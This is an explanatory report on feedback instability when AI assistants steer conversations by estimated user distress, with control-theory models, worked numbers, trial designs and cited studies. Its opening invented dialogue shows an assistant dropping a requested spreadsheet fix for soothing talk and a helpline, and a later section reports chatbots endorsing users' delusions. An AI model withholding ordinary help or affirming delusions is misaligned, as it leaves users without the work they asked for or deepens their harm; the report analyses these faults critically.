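# Feedback instability in conversational steering: when an AI system reacts to the effects of its own steering

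## How steering a conversation becomes a feedback loop

Feedback instability in conversational steering is a fault that can arise when an AI assistant adjusts its behaviour according to an estimate of the current state of the conversation or user, such as how distressed the user seems. This report calls that practice state-conditioned steering. The adjusted reply affects what the user writes next, and the system bases its next estimate on that message, so it partly reacts to the effects of its own earlier adjustments.

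An invented six-turn dialogue shows the mechanism. A man asks a chatbot for help with a broken spreadsheet formula. Before each reply, a detector scores his latest message for distress from 0 to 10. If the score is 6 or higher, the system tells the assistant to soften its language, ask about his feelings and go slowly on the task. On turn one he asks why the formula returns an error (score 1), and the assistant gives him a fix. On turn two he reports that the fix failed (score 3) and gets another. That one fails too, and on turn three he writes, "This is killing me, I've been at it for three hours." He is irritated, not distressed, but the message scores 7. The assistant says this sounds very hard and asks how he is coping, but doesn't offer a formula. On turn four he writes, "I'm fine. Why are you talking to me like that?" This scores 8, and the assistant suggests a break. On turn five he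 writes, "Stop it, I can't stand this," which scores 9, and the assistant gives him a helpline number. On turn six he writes, "Forget it, it's hopeless," which scores 10, and he closes the window after one more gentle reply.

The loop has five steps. The user writes a message. The detector turns the message into a number or label, the state estimate, which can differ from the true state. On turn three the estimate was 7, while the man's real distress was perhaps 1. A steering rule converts the estimate into an action, here the switch to careful behaviour at a score of 6. The assistant writes its reply under that action. The user reads the reply and writes the next message, which goes back to the detector. From turn four onwards he is complaining about the assistant's manner, so he would not have written the sentences that scored 8 and 9 without the earlier score of 7.

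Published systems already use feedback loops like this. *EmoPatient* (2026) describes a simulator for training in palliative-care communication. After every response, one component estimates the patient's emotional state, schedules a target state for the next response and inserts the resulting signals into the prompt. The system steers a simulated patient, and some of the intended trajectories include rising distress. An assistant that tries to calm people down uses the same kind of loop to reduce distress.

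### Ways to steer

The simplest method is to add instructions to the text that the model reads before it replies. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for one of the company's chatbot models, lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier fires or another condition holds, including an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations. Designers can choose how long an added instruction stays in force. Anthropic also offers developers a test version of a system message that applies only to the current turn, so that per-turn reminders do not pile up. Even then, the reply written under the instruction stays in the conversation and the model reads it again before the next turn, so some of the steering outlasts the instruction.

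Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process text. An engineer finds a direction in those numbers that goes with some behaviour and adds a push along it while the model is writing. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) builds this direction by comparing text that shows the behaviour with neutral text and keeping the internal features that differ most. A single number sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push brings the behaviour out or suppresses it. The paper also reports that strong pushes applied to every word make the text less fluent. In a conversation, the user may react to the clumsy prose as well as to the intended change of tone.

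A system can also hand the conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to do this for chats with signs of acute distress, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported complaints from paying users whose chats had been switched because of emotional or legally sensitive topics.

Steering can vary in strength or switch between separate modes. The size of an activation push, for example, can be adjusted slightly up or down. A system with modes picks one of several distinct ways of responding, such as normal and careful, so a tiny change in the score near the threshold can change the whole reply. Changing the model is always a choice between modes, but instructions can work either way, since a prompt can ask for "slightly warmer" or impose a complete protocol. Some systems combine the two.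 *Latent-IM* (2026) steers a speech model with a controller that keeps a running record of the activations over past turns and predicts the next conversational move, such as a question or an acknowledgement. Each move has a fixed steering strength, while a separate push that controls the length of the turn varies with the predicted length.

### The vocabulary of control

The terms for describing such loops come from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulation. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to dialogue, with one time step per turn. In its framework, the state is the model's latest output, the input is anything someone adjusts to influence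 that output, and the measurement is a score computed from the output. In a loop built around distress, the state of interest is in the user, and the system can observe it only through what the user types.

The target is the value the system tries to hold. In the spreadsheet dialogue the target was implicit (any score below 6 would do), while *EmoPatient* sets a new target each turn. Gain is how strongly one quantity in the loop responds to another. If a rule adds half a unit of steering for every point of measured distress above the target, its controller gain is 0.5. The user's gain is how many points their distress moves for each unit of steering. The designer chooses the controller's gain but has to discover the user's, which will differ from person to person and may change within a conversation.

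Delay is the time between an action and its measured effect. In a conversation it is at least one turn, because a reply on turn three can't affect the detector's score until turn four. Smoothing, or averaging the estimate over recent turns, adds more delay.

Negative feedback pushes the state back towards the target, and positive feedback pushes it further away. The same steering rule can produce either kind. When a careful tone calms a user and lowers the next score, the feedback is negative. With the same threshold, the rule produces positive feedback if the careful tone annoys the man with the spreadsheet and raises his next score. The kind of feedback depends on the rule, the detector and the user together, so it can't be determined from the system's code alone.

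In a closed loop, the user's next message responds to the steering, while in an open loop the user's messages are fixed in advance, as when a developer replays old chats through a new detector. Much published work falls between the two. *EmoLLM* (2026) uses a simulated user whose next reply depends on what the assistant has just said, in both training and evaluation. This closes the loop, but the simulated user's irritation at a change of tone may not resemble a real person's.

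### Layers, tokens and turns

Feedback can run at three speeds in a language model. The fastest loop runs across the layers as the model computes a single token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, corrects the steering as errors build up from one layer to the next. A slower loop runs across the tokens of one reply. Eshraghi and colleagues steer more often when the text so far has fallen behind its target, and they warn that "loops of this kind can oscillate or drift". They then work out which gains keep their controller stable, assuming that the model responds roughly linearly to steering.

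Both results show that the mathematics of feedback applies to language models, but neither includes the user. The layer loop and the token loop both finish before anyone reads the reply. A controller could hold every reply at exactly the intended level of gentleness and still fail the man with the spreadsheet, because gentleness was the wrong target and the controller could not detect that from the reply alone.

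Feedback instability in conversational steering occurs in the slowest of the three loops, which runs across turns. (Nosrati and colleagues point out that training on human ratings forms an even slower loop, but it runs over many conversations.) The turn-level loop also has few steps in which to settle. A reply may contain hundreds of tokens, while many conversations end within ten turns, so a proof that the loop eventually settles is of little use to someone who leaves after six turns.

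Subaharan (2026) ran an experiment close to this time scale in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, giving a chatbot a mood score. On every turn, a word-list sentiment analyser scored the user's and model's text together, an update rule turned that score into a mood, and a prompt passed the mood back to the model. The user's side was a fixed script of 25 turns, hostile from turn 6 and conciliatory from turn 14. The chatbot's own words could therefore affect its later replies through the mood score, but the scripted user could not react. Subaharan varied the update rule's inertia, which is how strongly the mood kept moving in the direction it was already going. With moderate inertia, the mood recovered in all five runs but overshot on the way up. With high inertia, it failed to return above neutral in any of the five runs.

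Subaharan interprets the high-inertia result as a stuck mood, but those runs may instead show a slow swing that the end of the dialogue cut short. If the sentiment score stays constant, the update rule alone makes the mood swing around that score. The period is about 14 turns at the moderate setting and about 28 at the high one, which is longer than the whole script. Five runs per setting on one script and one small model are not enough to tell which reading is right, but a longer script would be.

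### How an accurate detector can still fail

Three faults recur in turn-level loops. In oscillation, the state keeps swinging back and forth or the system keeps switching between modes, because of the loop itself or noise near a threshold. In an escalation spiral, each response over several turns pushes the state further in the direction that triggered it, as happened with the spreadsheet. In lock-in, the system stays in a mode after the reason for entering it has gone.

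A detector that does well in testing can still cause all three, because its accuracy is usually measured on fixed transcripts, and steering changes the mix of messages it receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set holds 1,000 messages and that 10 of them are complaints about an assistant's soothing tone. A detector that gets all 10 wrong and everything else right is 99% accurate. In live use, a single false alarm switches on the soothing tone, and the next few messages may be almost all complaints of this kind, which the detector gets wrong. Errors also stop being independent, because a wrong score on one message influences the next message, which cannot happen in a fixed transcript.

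Even a perfect detector would not be enough to prevent escalation. If being handled like a patient upsets a user, the detector will correctly report the growing distress, and a rule that responds to distress with more careful handling will make the distress worse.

Too much gain and a delay are enough to cause oscillation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user is 4 points more heated than the target and would stay there if left alone. The system measures the heat exactly each time, but it steers hard enough to cool the user by 8 points. The user is now 4 points too flat, and an equally strong correction makes them 4 points too heated again. Cheng and colleagues observed something related in an experiment where the roles were reversed and a scripted user steered the model. The user asked for a story at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after a miss told the model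 both the level requested and the level produced. The feedback had the right sign and included the exact measured score, yet over five turns the replies overshot the target where one would expect them to settle. For two of the three small models, the effect was more visible when the opening request included five worked examples. The study didn't test how people react to steering, but it shows that exact measurement in a dialogue doesn't guarantee convergence.

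The steering rule alone can cause lock-in. Many rules use hysteresis, which means they have one threshold for entering a mode and a different one for leaving it. This keeps the system from switching back and forth when the score hovers around a single threshold. Suppose careful mode begins at a score of 6 and ends only below 2. If a user is briefly upset, then returns to an ordinary level of 3 and stays there, the assistant will remain in careful mode until the conversation ends, even though every score is correct.

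## Writing the loop as equations and estimating its strength

Two equations describe the turn-level loop when the steering strength is adjustable. Intensity here means how far the user is above or below the target, so 4 is four points too heated and −4 is four points too flat.

next intensity = a × intensity − b × steering + disturbance

steering = k × measured intensity

The first equation describes the user. In it, a is persistence, the share of the current deviation that would carry over to the next turn without steering. If a = 1, an upset user stays just as upset. If a = 0, the mood is gone by the next message, and if a is above 1, it grows by itself. The user's gain, b, is the number of points of intensity removed per unit of steering, and it is negative for users who react against the steering. The disturbance is everything else that changes the user's state between turns, such as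 a spreadsheet fix that fails. The second equation describes the system, and k is the controller gain.

If the measurement is exact, putting the second equation into the first gives a single rule:

next intensity = (a − bk) × intensity + disturbance

The closed-loop factor, a − bk, is the share of a deviation that remains after one turn with steering on. The running example uses invented values, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Without steering, a user who starts 4 points too heated goes to 3.2, then 2.6, then 2.0. With k = 0.8, the factor is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the same user goes to 1.6, then 0.6, then 0.3. With k = 2.4, the factor is −0.4, so the user overshoots to −1.6 and then comes back to 0.6. If k is high enough to push the factor below −1, the swings grow instead of shrinking. The user in the previous section who flipped between 4 and −4 had a = 1 and bk = 2, so the factor was exactly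 −1.

Steering of this kind shrinks the effect of a lasting disturbance but can't remove it, because the steering weakens as the user gets closer to the target. Suppose the software keeps failing and adds 1 point of intensity every turn. Without steering, the user in the running example settles 5 points above the target, which is 1 / (1 − 0.8). With k = 0.8, the user settles about 1.7 points above it, which is 1 / (1 − 0.4).

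The unit of steering is arbitrary. If an engineer relabels an activation push of 1 as a push of 10, b becomes ten times smaller and k ten times larger, but bk stays the same. Two systems with the same k can therefore behave differently, and only bk is comparable between them.

This simplified model assumes that doubling the steering doubles the effect, that a and b stay fixed during a conversation, and that only the latest reply matters. These assumptions are more plausible for small deviations than for large ones, such as when a user is furious.

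### Why ordinary logs cannot separate a from b

An engineer needs to know a and b to choose k. Fitting the first equation to logged conversations can't give their separate values if the system always followed its own rule. Steering then equals k times intensity on every turn, so the two quantities rise and fall together, and no calculation can separate their effects on the user. The engineer can estimate only the combined factor from the logs.

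Suppose a system has always run with k = 0.8 and the logs show a factor of 0.4. At least four kinds of user fit that figure perfectly:

| User (invented) | a | b | Factor in the logs, k = 0.8 | Factor with steering off | Factor with k doubled to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unaffected by steering | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Escalates without steering | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
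| Reacts against steering | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The right decision differs from row to row. Steering is useless for the second user, is the only thing preventing a runaway for the third, and causes the whole problem for the fourth. More logs of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not rule out any row.

Control engineers have long known about this. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2017) state the general result in *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems*. Even someone who knows the feedback rule exactly can recover only the combined behaviour, and a space of parameter values fits that behaviour. With one intensity and one steering variable, that space is a line, here a = 0.4 + 0.8b. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an industrial example in which engineers can determine a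 process's parameters uniquely in an open loop but not once a controller is running.

In real logs, steering is rarely exactly proportional to intensity, because the system may cap the steering, smooth its estimate or use a threshold. A regression will then return separate values for a and b, but these rely heavily on the straight-line model being right, because the departures from proportion are small and depend on the conversation.

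### Varying the steering at random

The remedy is to make part of the steering independent of the user:

steering = k × measured intensity + a small random amount

Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *Input Perturbations for Adaptive Control and Learning*, analyse rules of this form, with random amounts that average zero and are unrelated to the disturbances. Adding these amounts worsens performance because the system sometimes steers more or less than it estimates is best. Their bound on this loss includes the sum of the squared random amounts, so doubling the amounts quadruples that part of the bound.

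In the running example, let a coin flip add or subtract 0.5 units of steering on each turn. On average, the two groups of turns then differ only by 1 unit of steering, so the difference in the users' next intensity is b. If the next intensity is 0.5 points lower after the stronger push, b is 0.5, and the logged factor then gives a = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Estimating b precisely can take many turns. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (again an invented figure), getting a standard error of 0.1 takes about 900 randomised turns, or 90 conversations of ten turns. If the coin flip moves the steering by only 0.25 units each way, it takes about 3,600 turns.

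The same data can also be used to test the model. Two turns after a change in steering, its effect should be a − bk times its initial size, which is 40% in the example. A much larger effect at that point would suggest that the steered reply is still influencing the user or the assistant.

Another option is to vary k itself. If randomly chosen conversations run at k = 0.4 and the others at 0.8, the factors measured from the logs are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives two equations for the two unknowns. The assignment has to be random because if a team gives the higher k to its angriest customers, the two groups may also differ in a. For a system with modes, the natural place to randomize is near the threshold, for example at scores between 5 and 7, where the designers have the least reason to prefer either mode.

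Health researchers already have a design for this, the micro-randomised trial, in which they randomise the same person at every point where an app might intervene and measure an outcome soon afterwards. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines the quantity to estimate, the excursion effect, as the expected difference in that outcome between delivering and withholding the intervention, given the person's recent history and availability. In the turn model, the excursion effect of one extra unit of steering on the next turn's intensity is −b. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day example in which participants were randomly assigned each day to receive one of six kinds of supportive text message or no message, and rated their mood three hours later.

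*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to a system built on language models. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised with simulated patients, and after each session the software chose one of four review activities at random. The median student had 7 draws. Students rated AI feedback combined with reflection on individual utterances at 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.61 for the plainest activity, a statistically significant difference despite the small class. However, students' use of strong questions dropped in the practice session after that same activity, so how well the activity appears to work depends on which outcome a team measures. Because the trial randomised between sessions, it cannot estimate b within a conversation.

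Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe the turn-level version, in which the experimenter observes the conversation so far and then randomises the next message. They also explain why randomising only the chatbot's general manner is not a substitute. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll are both randomly assigned an uncivil chatbot. The therapist steers the exchange back towards civility while the troll escalates it, so each partly determines how much incivility they experience. Comparing users by the tone they ended up with would therefore mix the effect of the tone with the effect of differences between the users who helped produce it.

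Short conversations also make it hard to estimate b for a single user. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* notes that a daily medication reminder allows more than 100 randomisations per person in four months, while a ten-turn chat allows ten at most. An engineer therefore has to pool data from many users, which gives an average b. An average of 0.5 could mean that b is 1.0 for half the users and zero for the rest.

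Randomising replies to distressed users has ethical limits. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital interventions, describes a trial of prompts for people trying not to smoke in which people are never randomised or prompted while driving. A conversational system can exclude moments in the same way. A message that suggests a risk of self-harm should get the fixed safety response, and the system should randomise only between replies that a clinician would find equally acceptable. Users should also have agreed to take part. Such trials can still include distressed people, and *Optimizing an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Microintervention Via a Mobile App* is a protocol for running them among distressed students and people with bipolar disorder. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a protocol for the mental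 health app Wysa, starts with an ordinary four-week trial, partly to find out how often users meet the criteria for an intervention, and uses the result to set the randomisation.

Excluding users also limits what a team can learn because, as Fresh and Shin point out, turn-level randomisation identifies effects only for the conversation histories at which it takes place. A team that excludes every acutely distressed user won't learn b for them, and extrapolating linearly from mildly annoyed users is a poor way to estimate it.

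### Influence in logs that nobody randomised

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots and users reinforce each other's delusions. They judged that manipulating a chatbot to find out would be unethical, so they used chat logs instead. Nineteen people donated 390,447 messages. The researchers found these people through media contacts and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one had mostly used GPT-5, while the model is unknown for the other eight. A language model labelled 15.3% of the human messages and 28.6% of the chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion.

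Their statistical model has four pathways: chatbot to human, human to chatbot, and each speaker's influence on their own later messages. Each pathway has a running total, which rises by one whenever the influencing speaker sends a message that endorses a delusion. The total shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn of the influenced speaker. A coefficient converts what remains into a change in the log-odds that the influenced speaker's message endorses a delusion. (Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before half the influence fades.

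| Pathway | Coefficient (95% interval) | Half-life in turns | Average influence, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to human | 1.25 (0.88 to 1.61) | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 (4.35 to 7.01) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.44) | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Human to themselves | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.25) | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The running total decays once before it affects anything, so a user message has less effect than the very large human-to-chatbot coefficient suggests. Combining the published coefficients and decay rates shows that one delusional message from the user raises the log-odds for the chatbot's next reply by about 1.26, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. One from the chatbot raises the log-odds for the user's next message by about 0.53, which multiplies the odds by 1.7. The user's influence then fades so quickly that by the third turn the chatbot's is larger.

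The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest on average, and during about a quarter of chatbot messages it multiplied the odds of endorsement by more than seven. This is plausible, since the chatbot rereads its earlier replies on every turn, but the turn model has no term for this influence. After a system changes the tone, the assistant's earlier replies may pull it back toward the old one. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after producing a harmful message, as well as whether it avoids producing one.

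To test for a two-way loop, the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot-to-human pathway. The full model fitted much better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with hundreds of thousands of messages, even a weak dependence would give a tiny p-value, so the test is stronger evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's than it is of a large influence.

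The method also can't establish causation on its own. It relies on the idea behind Granger causality, in which one series "causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond those based on the other's past alone. A hidden third factor can produce the same pattern. If a user's conviction is deepening for reasons outside the chat, the chatbot may pick this up from hints that the labels miss and endorse the delusion one message before the user states it outright. The chatbot would then appear to be leading the user.

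The labelling model also made errors, which the analysis did not account for. Judged against the majority view of three human raters, a third of the user messages it flagged were false alarms (precision 0.67), and it missed a fifth of the messages it should have flagged. The people in the sample came forward because they had severe experiences, so the figures can't be generalized to ordinary users.

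None of these coefficients is an estimate of the controller gain k, because no system in the study measured delusion and steered against it. The chatbot-to-human coefficient is the closest to b, but it describes how endorsing a delusion affects the log-odds of a label. The human self-influence decays by a factor of about 0.75 per turn, and its similarity to a = 0.8 in the running example is a coincidence.

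### How accurate the readings are

The equations so far assume that the system measures intensity exactly, but in the best available field data it doesn't. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 people use an emotional-support companion for 14 days, in 1,093 sessions. In each session the participant described an event, had a guided conversation of about ten turns, and rated their own feelings before and after on 9-point scales. The companion, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the same ratings from text alone and didn't show participants its estimates.

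| Scale, before the conversation | Correlation with self-report | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (unpleasant to pleasant) | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Dominance (sense of control) | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| Arousal (calm to activated) | 0.24 | 1.65 |

The companion tracked valence moderately well and arousal hardly at all. (The longer report of the deployment, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), gives 0.67 for valence and the same average error.) Even when arousal was reduced to a choice between low and high, the estimates agreed with the users only 62% of the time, when chance would give 55%. The system transcribed spoken input before making any estimates, so it couldn't use tone of voice. The poor arousal estimates are a problem for steering against heat or agitation, which resembles arousal more than valence.

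In the turn model, a reading error adds a term of its own:

next intensity = (a − bk) × intensity − bk × error + disturbance

The system steers against the error as if it were real and passes it on to the user, multiplied by bk. An average error of 1.65 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 if the errors follow a bell curve. The table below applies that figure to the running example, assuming errors that are independent from turn to turn and invented disturbances with a standard deviation of 1. It gives the standard deviation of the user's intensity around the target over a long conversation.

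| Controller gain k | Exact reading | Reading about as noisy as PAIR's arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.89 |

The best gain is k = 1.6 with an exact reading but only about 0.5 with the noisy reading, where k = 1.6 is worse than no steering. A team that tunes k on simulated users whose mood it knows exactly will therefore tend to set it too high.

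Noise also biases the estimate of a downward. With steering off and the same noise, regressing each reading on the previous one would give a persistence of about 0.33 instead of 0.8, because much of each reading is error that doesn't carry over to the next. The engineer would conclude that users calm down faster on their own than they do. Noise doesn't bias the randomised estimate of b, because the coin flips are independent of the errors, but it does increase the number of turns required.

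Randomisation doesn't help if the steering changes the error, and the PAIR results suggest that it can. The arousal estimates averaged 0.13 points below the self-reports before the conversation and 1.10 points below afterwards. Users reported an average rise in arousal of 0.33 points, while the companion's estimates imply a fall of about 0.63. An engineer who judged the guidance by the estimates would get the sign of the change wrong. One possible reason is that the second estimate drew on the whole transcript, including the companion's soothing words. The deployment had no comparison group without guidance, so the cause of the real rise can't be determined, but the estimates and self-reports moved in opposite directions whatever the cause.

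A bias like this doesn't average out over turns as independent noise does. In the running example with k = 0.8, a detector that always reads 1.1 points too low would keep the user about 0.7 points above the target. Checking for it requires some ratings from the users themselves, collected on both the stronger and the weaker side of the coin flip. General satisfaction won't reveal it, because PAIR's users felt well understood (5.45 out of 7 on average) and that feeling was almost unrelated to the size of the numerical errors.

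Users may also adapt to the detector. Eight of the 19 participants said the companion had misjudged how strongly they felt. Quan and colleagues report that one of them began softening her wording so the companion would not exaggerate her feelings, while another began stating her emotions outright because its readings seemed too flat. Once people adjust their wording for the detector, the same words no longer indicate the same intensity, so an accuracy figure from the first week may not hold in the second. The participants were also young, averaging 25 years old, and none was receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment, so the accuracy for people in serious distress remains unknown.

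## Recognising oscillation between modes

Each turn multiplies the user's deviation from the target by the closed-loop factor, a − bk, so this factor determines whether adjustable steering settles or swings. After n turns, a deviation of 4 points has become 4 × (a − bk)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero only if the factor lies between −1 and 1 (the stability condition). If the factor is negative, the user crosses the target on every turn, and these swings die out if the factor is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1. If the factor is above 1, the deviation grows without the user crossing the target, which is escalation rather than oscillation.

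In the running example (a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, both invented), a user who starts 4 points too heated responds to three controller gains like this:

| Controller gain k | Factor | Intensity on successive turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 | Smooth return |
| 3 | −0.7 | 4, −2.8, 2.0, −1.4 | Shrinking swings |
| 4 | −1.2 | 4, −4.8, 5.8, −6.9 | Growing swings |

The limit is k = 3.6, the gain at which 0.8 − 0.5k = −1. The general formula is (1 + a) / b, so the limit differs from user to user. If a is 0.8 for everyone but the average b of 0.5 comes from a responsive half with b = 1 and an unaffected half with b = 0, the limit for the responsive half is only 1.8. A team that chose k = 2.4 from the average would expect a factor of −0.4 and a mild overshoot, but half its users would have a factor of −1.6 and growing swings. Averaging the logs across users could hide these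 swings, because on any given turn some conversations are too heated while others are too flat.

Real systems cap their steering, so the swings eventually stop growing. If the system in the last row can apply at most 8 units, the user eventually alternates between about 2.2 points above the target and 2.2 below it. Swings of constant size in a log can therefore come from a gain well above the stability limit.

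Gains just under the limit are also a problem, because every new disturbance restarts the swings. With exact readings and the invented disturbances from the previous section, the user's intensity varies least at k = 1.6. At k = 3.2 it varies as much as it would without steering, and between 3.2 and 3.6 it varies more, even though the loop is still stable.

### The effect of a one-turn delay

Suppose the detector is slow, so the system writes each reply using the reading from the turn before. The rule becomes:

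next intensity = a × intensity − bk × previous intensity + disturbance

To find the limit on k, we look for patterns in which each turn multiplies the intensity by some number z. Without the disturbance, the rule then gives z² − az + bk = 0. When the loop swings, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √(bk), so the swings shrink only if bk is below 1. With b = 0.5, the limit falls from 3.6 to 2.

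A gain of 1.8 shows the difference. With a fresh reading the factor is −0.1, and a deviation of 4 points almost disappears in one turn. With the delayed reading, a user who was on target and then becomes 4 points too heated goes through this sequence:

4, 3.2, −1.0, −3.7, −2.0, 1.7, 3.2, 1.0, −2.1, −2.6, −0.2, 2.2

When the user is at 4, the system does nothing because it is still using the calm reading from the turn before. By the time the user has reached −1.0 and needs no more cooling, the system is responding to the earlier 3.2 and pushes them down to −3.7. The swings fade by about 5% a turn. The angle of the complex solutions has a cosine of a / (2√(bk)), or 0.42, which makes it 65 degrees, so a full swing takes 360 / 65, or about 5.5 turns.

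The length of a swing therefore helps identify its cause. Adjustable steering that crosses the target on every turn suggests too much gain on a fresh reading, while a swing lasting five or six turns suggests a stale reading. In this example, intensities three turns apart have a correlation of about −0.8, and those five or six turns apart have a correlation of about 0.6. An engineer needs many conversations to see such a pattern, because ten turns contain fewer than two full swings. If a user left after the fourth turn, the system would appear to have calmed them too much only once.

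Delay also lowers the gain above which the user is better off without steering, to roughly k = 1.5. With the same disturbances as before, k = 1.8 gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.67 without steering.

### Flipping between two modes

A system with modes can oscillate even when it measures the user's intensity exactly and without delay. In this invented example, intensity is a score from 0 to 10. Each turn, the score moves halfway towards 6 in normal mode, perhaps because the task is frustrating, and halfway towards 2 in careful mode. The system has a single threshold and uses careful mode whenever the score is 4 or higher.

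| Turn | Score | Mode | Next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Normal | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | Careful | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.25 | Normal | 4.63 |
| 4 | 4.63 | Careful | 3.31 |
| 5 | 3.31 | Normal | 4.66 |

The mode flips on every turn, and the scores eventually alternate between 3.33 and 4.67. Neither mode can last, because normal mode raises the score above the threshold and careful mode lowers it again. This happens whenever the threshold lies between the levels where the score would settle if the system stayed in each mode. With a threshold of 7, the system would stay in normal mode and the score would settle at 6, and with a threshold of 1, it would stay in careful mode and the score would settle at 2.

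The modes don't have to alternate every turn. If the threshold is 5.5, the same user gets three turns of normal mode, then one turn of careful mode, and the cycle repeats.

Lowering the gain stops oscillation in adjustable steering, but a system with modes has no equivalent setting. Making careful mode milder reduces the swings in the score, but the system keeps switching modes as long as careful mode still brings the score below 4. A later section covers the usual remedies, hysteresis and a minimum dwell time.

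This fault is easier to see in the mode log than in the scores. The scores in the example swing by only 1.3 points, which is less than the average error of 1.65 points (on a 9-point scale) in PAIR's arousal estimates. The swing might therefore not stand out in a plot of noisy readings.

### Telling a cycle from noise or a real change

Detector noise can flip the mode even without feedback. Suppose a user's true score stays at 3.5 in both modes and the detector's errors have a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of readings will reach the threshold of 4, and the mode will change from one turn to the next about 43% of the time. If p is the chance that a reading reaches the threshold, the switch rate is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

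A switch rate clearly above half is therefore evidence of a cycle, if the errors are independent from turn to turn. The two-mode user above switches on every turn when the readings are exact. The rate falls to about three-quarters with an error of 1 point and about two-thirds with an error of 2 points. A single conversation is weak evidence. If noise flips the mode half the time, one in 512 ten-turn conversations will switch at every opportunity by chance, and a large service would log many of those. A rate of half or less doesn't rule out a cycle, since the user with the threshold of 5.5 switches exactly half the time.

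The mode may also flip because the user's situation has changed. A fix works, then the spreadsheet breaks again, and the user's mood follows. Here the system is doing its job, and suppressing the switches would make it worse. Three tests help to separate these causes:

| Test | Cycle in the loop | Detector noise | Real change in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same message repeatedly | Scores stay on one side of the threshold | Scores fall on both sides | Scores stay on one side |
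| Hold the mode fixed and keep scoring | Scores cross the threshold at most once | Scores keep crossing at random | Scores keep crossing as events unfold |
| Compare the timing of switches | Switches follow earlier switches at regular intervals | No pattern | Switches follow events in the user's account |

A detector with no randomness gives the same message the same score every time, so the engineer should score several rewordings with the same meaning. Scores that agree can still be wrong, and the detector in the spreadsheet dialogue might well score "This is killing me" at 7 on every attempt.

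Holding the mode fixed is the most direct test for a cycle, because it stops the score from affecting the assistant's behaviour. In the two-mode example, if the system stays in normal mode, a user at 3.33 goes to 4.67, 5.33 and then 5.67, crossing the threshold once and staying above it. The team should choose the conversations and the starting turn at random, again excluding messages that suggest a risk of self-harm. Replaying old logs with the mode held fixed would not work, because the users' messages already reflect their reactions to the original switches.

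For the timing test, raters can read only the user's messages, without the assistant's replies or the mode labels, and mark where the user's situation changed. They should separately mark remarks about the assistant's manner, such as "Why are you talking to me like that?", because these reflect a real change in the user that the steering caused.

Statistical models of slow emotional change may help with this marking. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) divides dialogues into lasting emotional regimes and gives a language model a summary of them. In a rubric-based evaluation, the summaries significantly improved replies in emotionally unstable medical consultations but not in stable ones, which is some evidence that the regimes pick up real shifts. But a method that looks for lasting states may treat a flip on every turn as noise within one regime,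 so it is better suited to finding real changes than cycles.

Asking users whether they noticed any switching is a poor substitute for these tests. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a system that reads a user's facial expression through a webcam and can change its explanation style mid-reply, for example by simplifying the language. The loop through the user therefore closes within a single reply, faster than the turn-level loop. To prevent rapid "flickering" between styles, the system uses hysteresis and waits three seconds between changes. None of the twenty people who tried it reported an abrupt shift.

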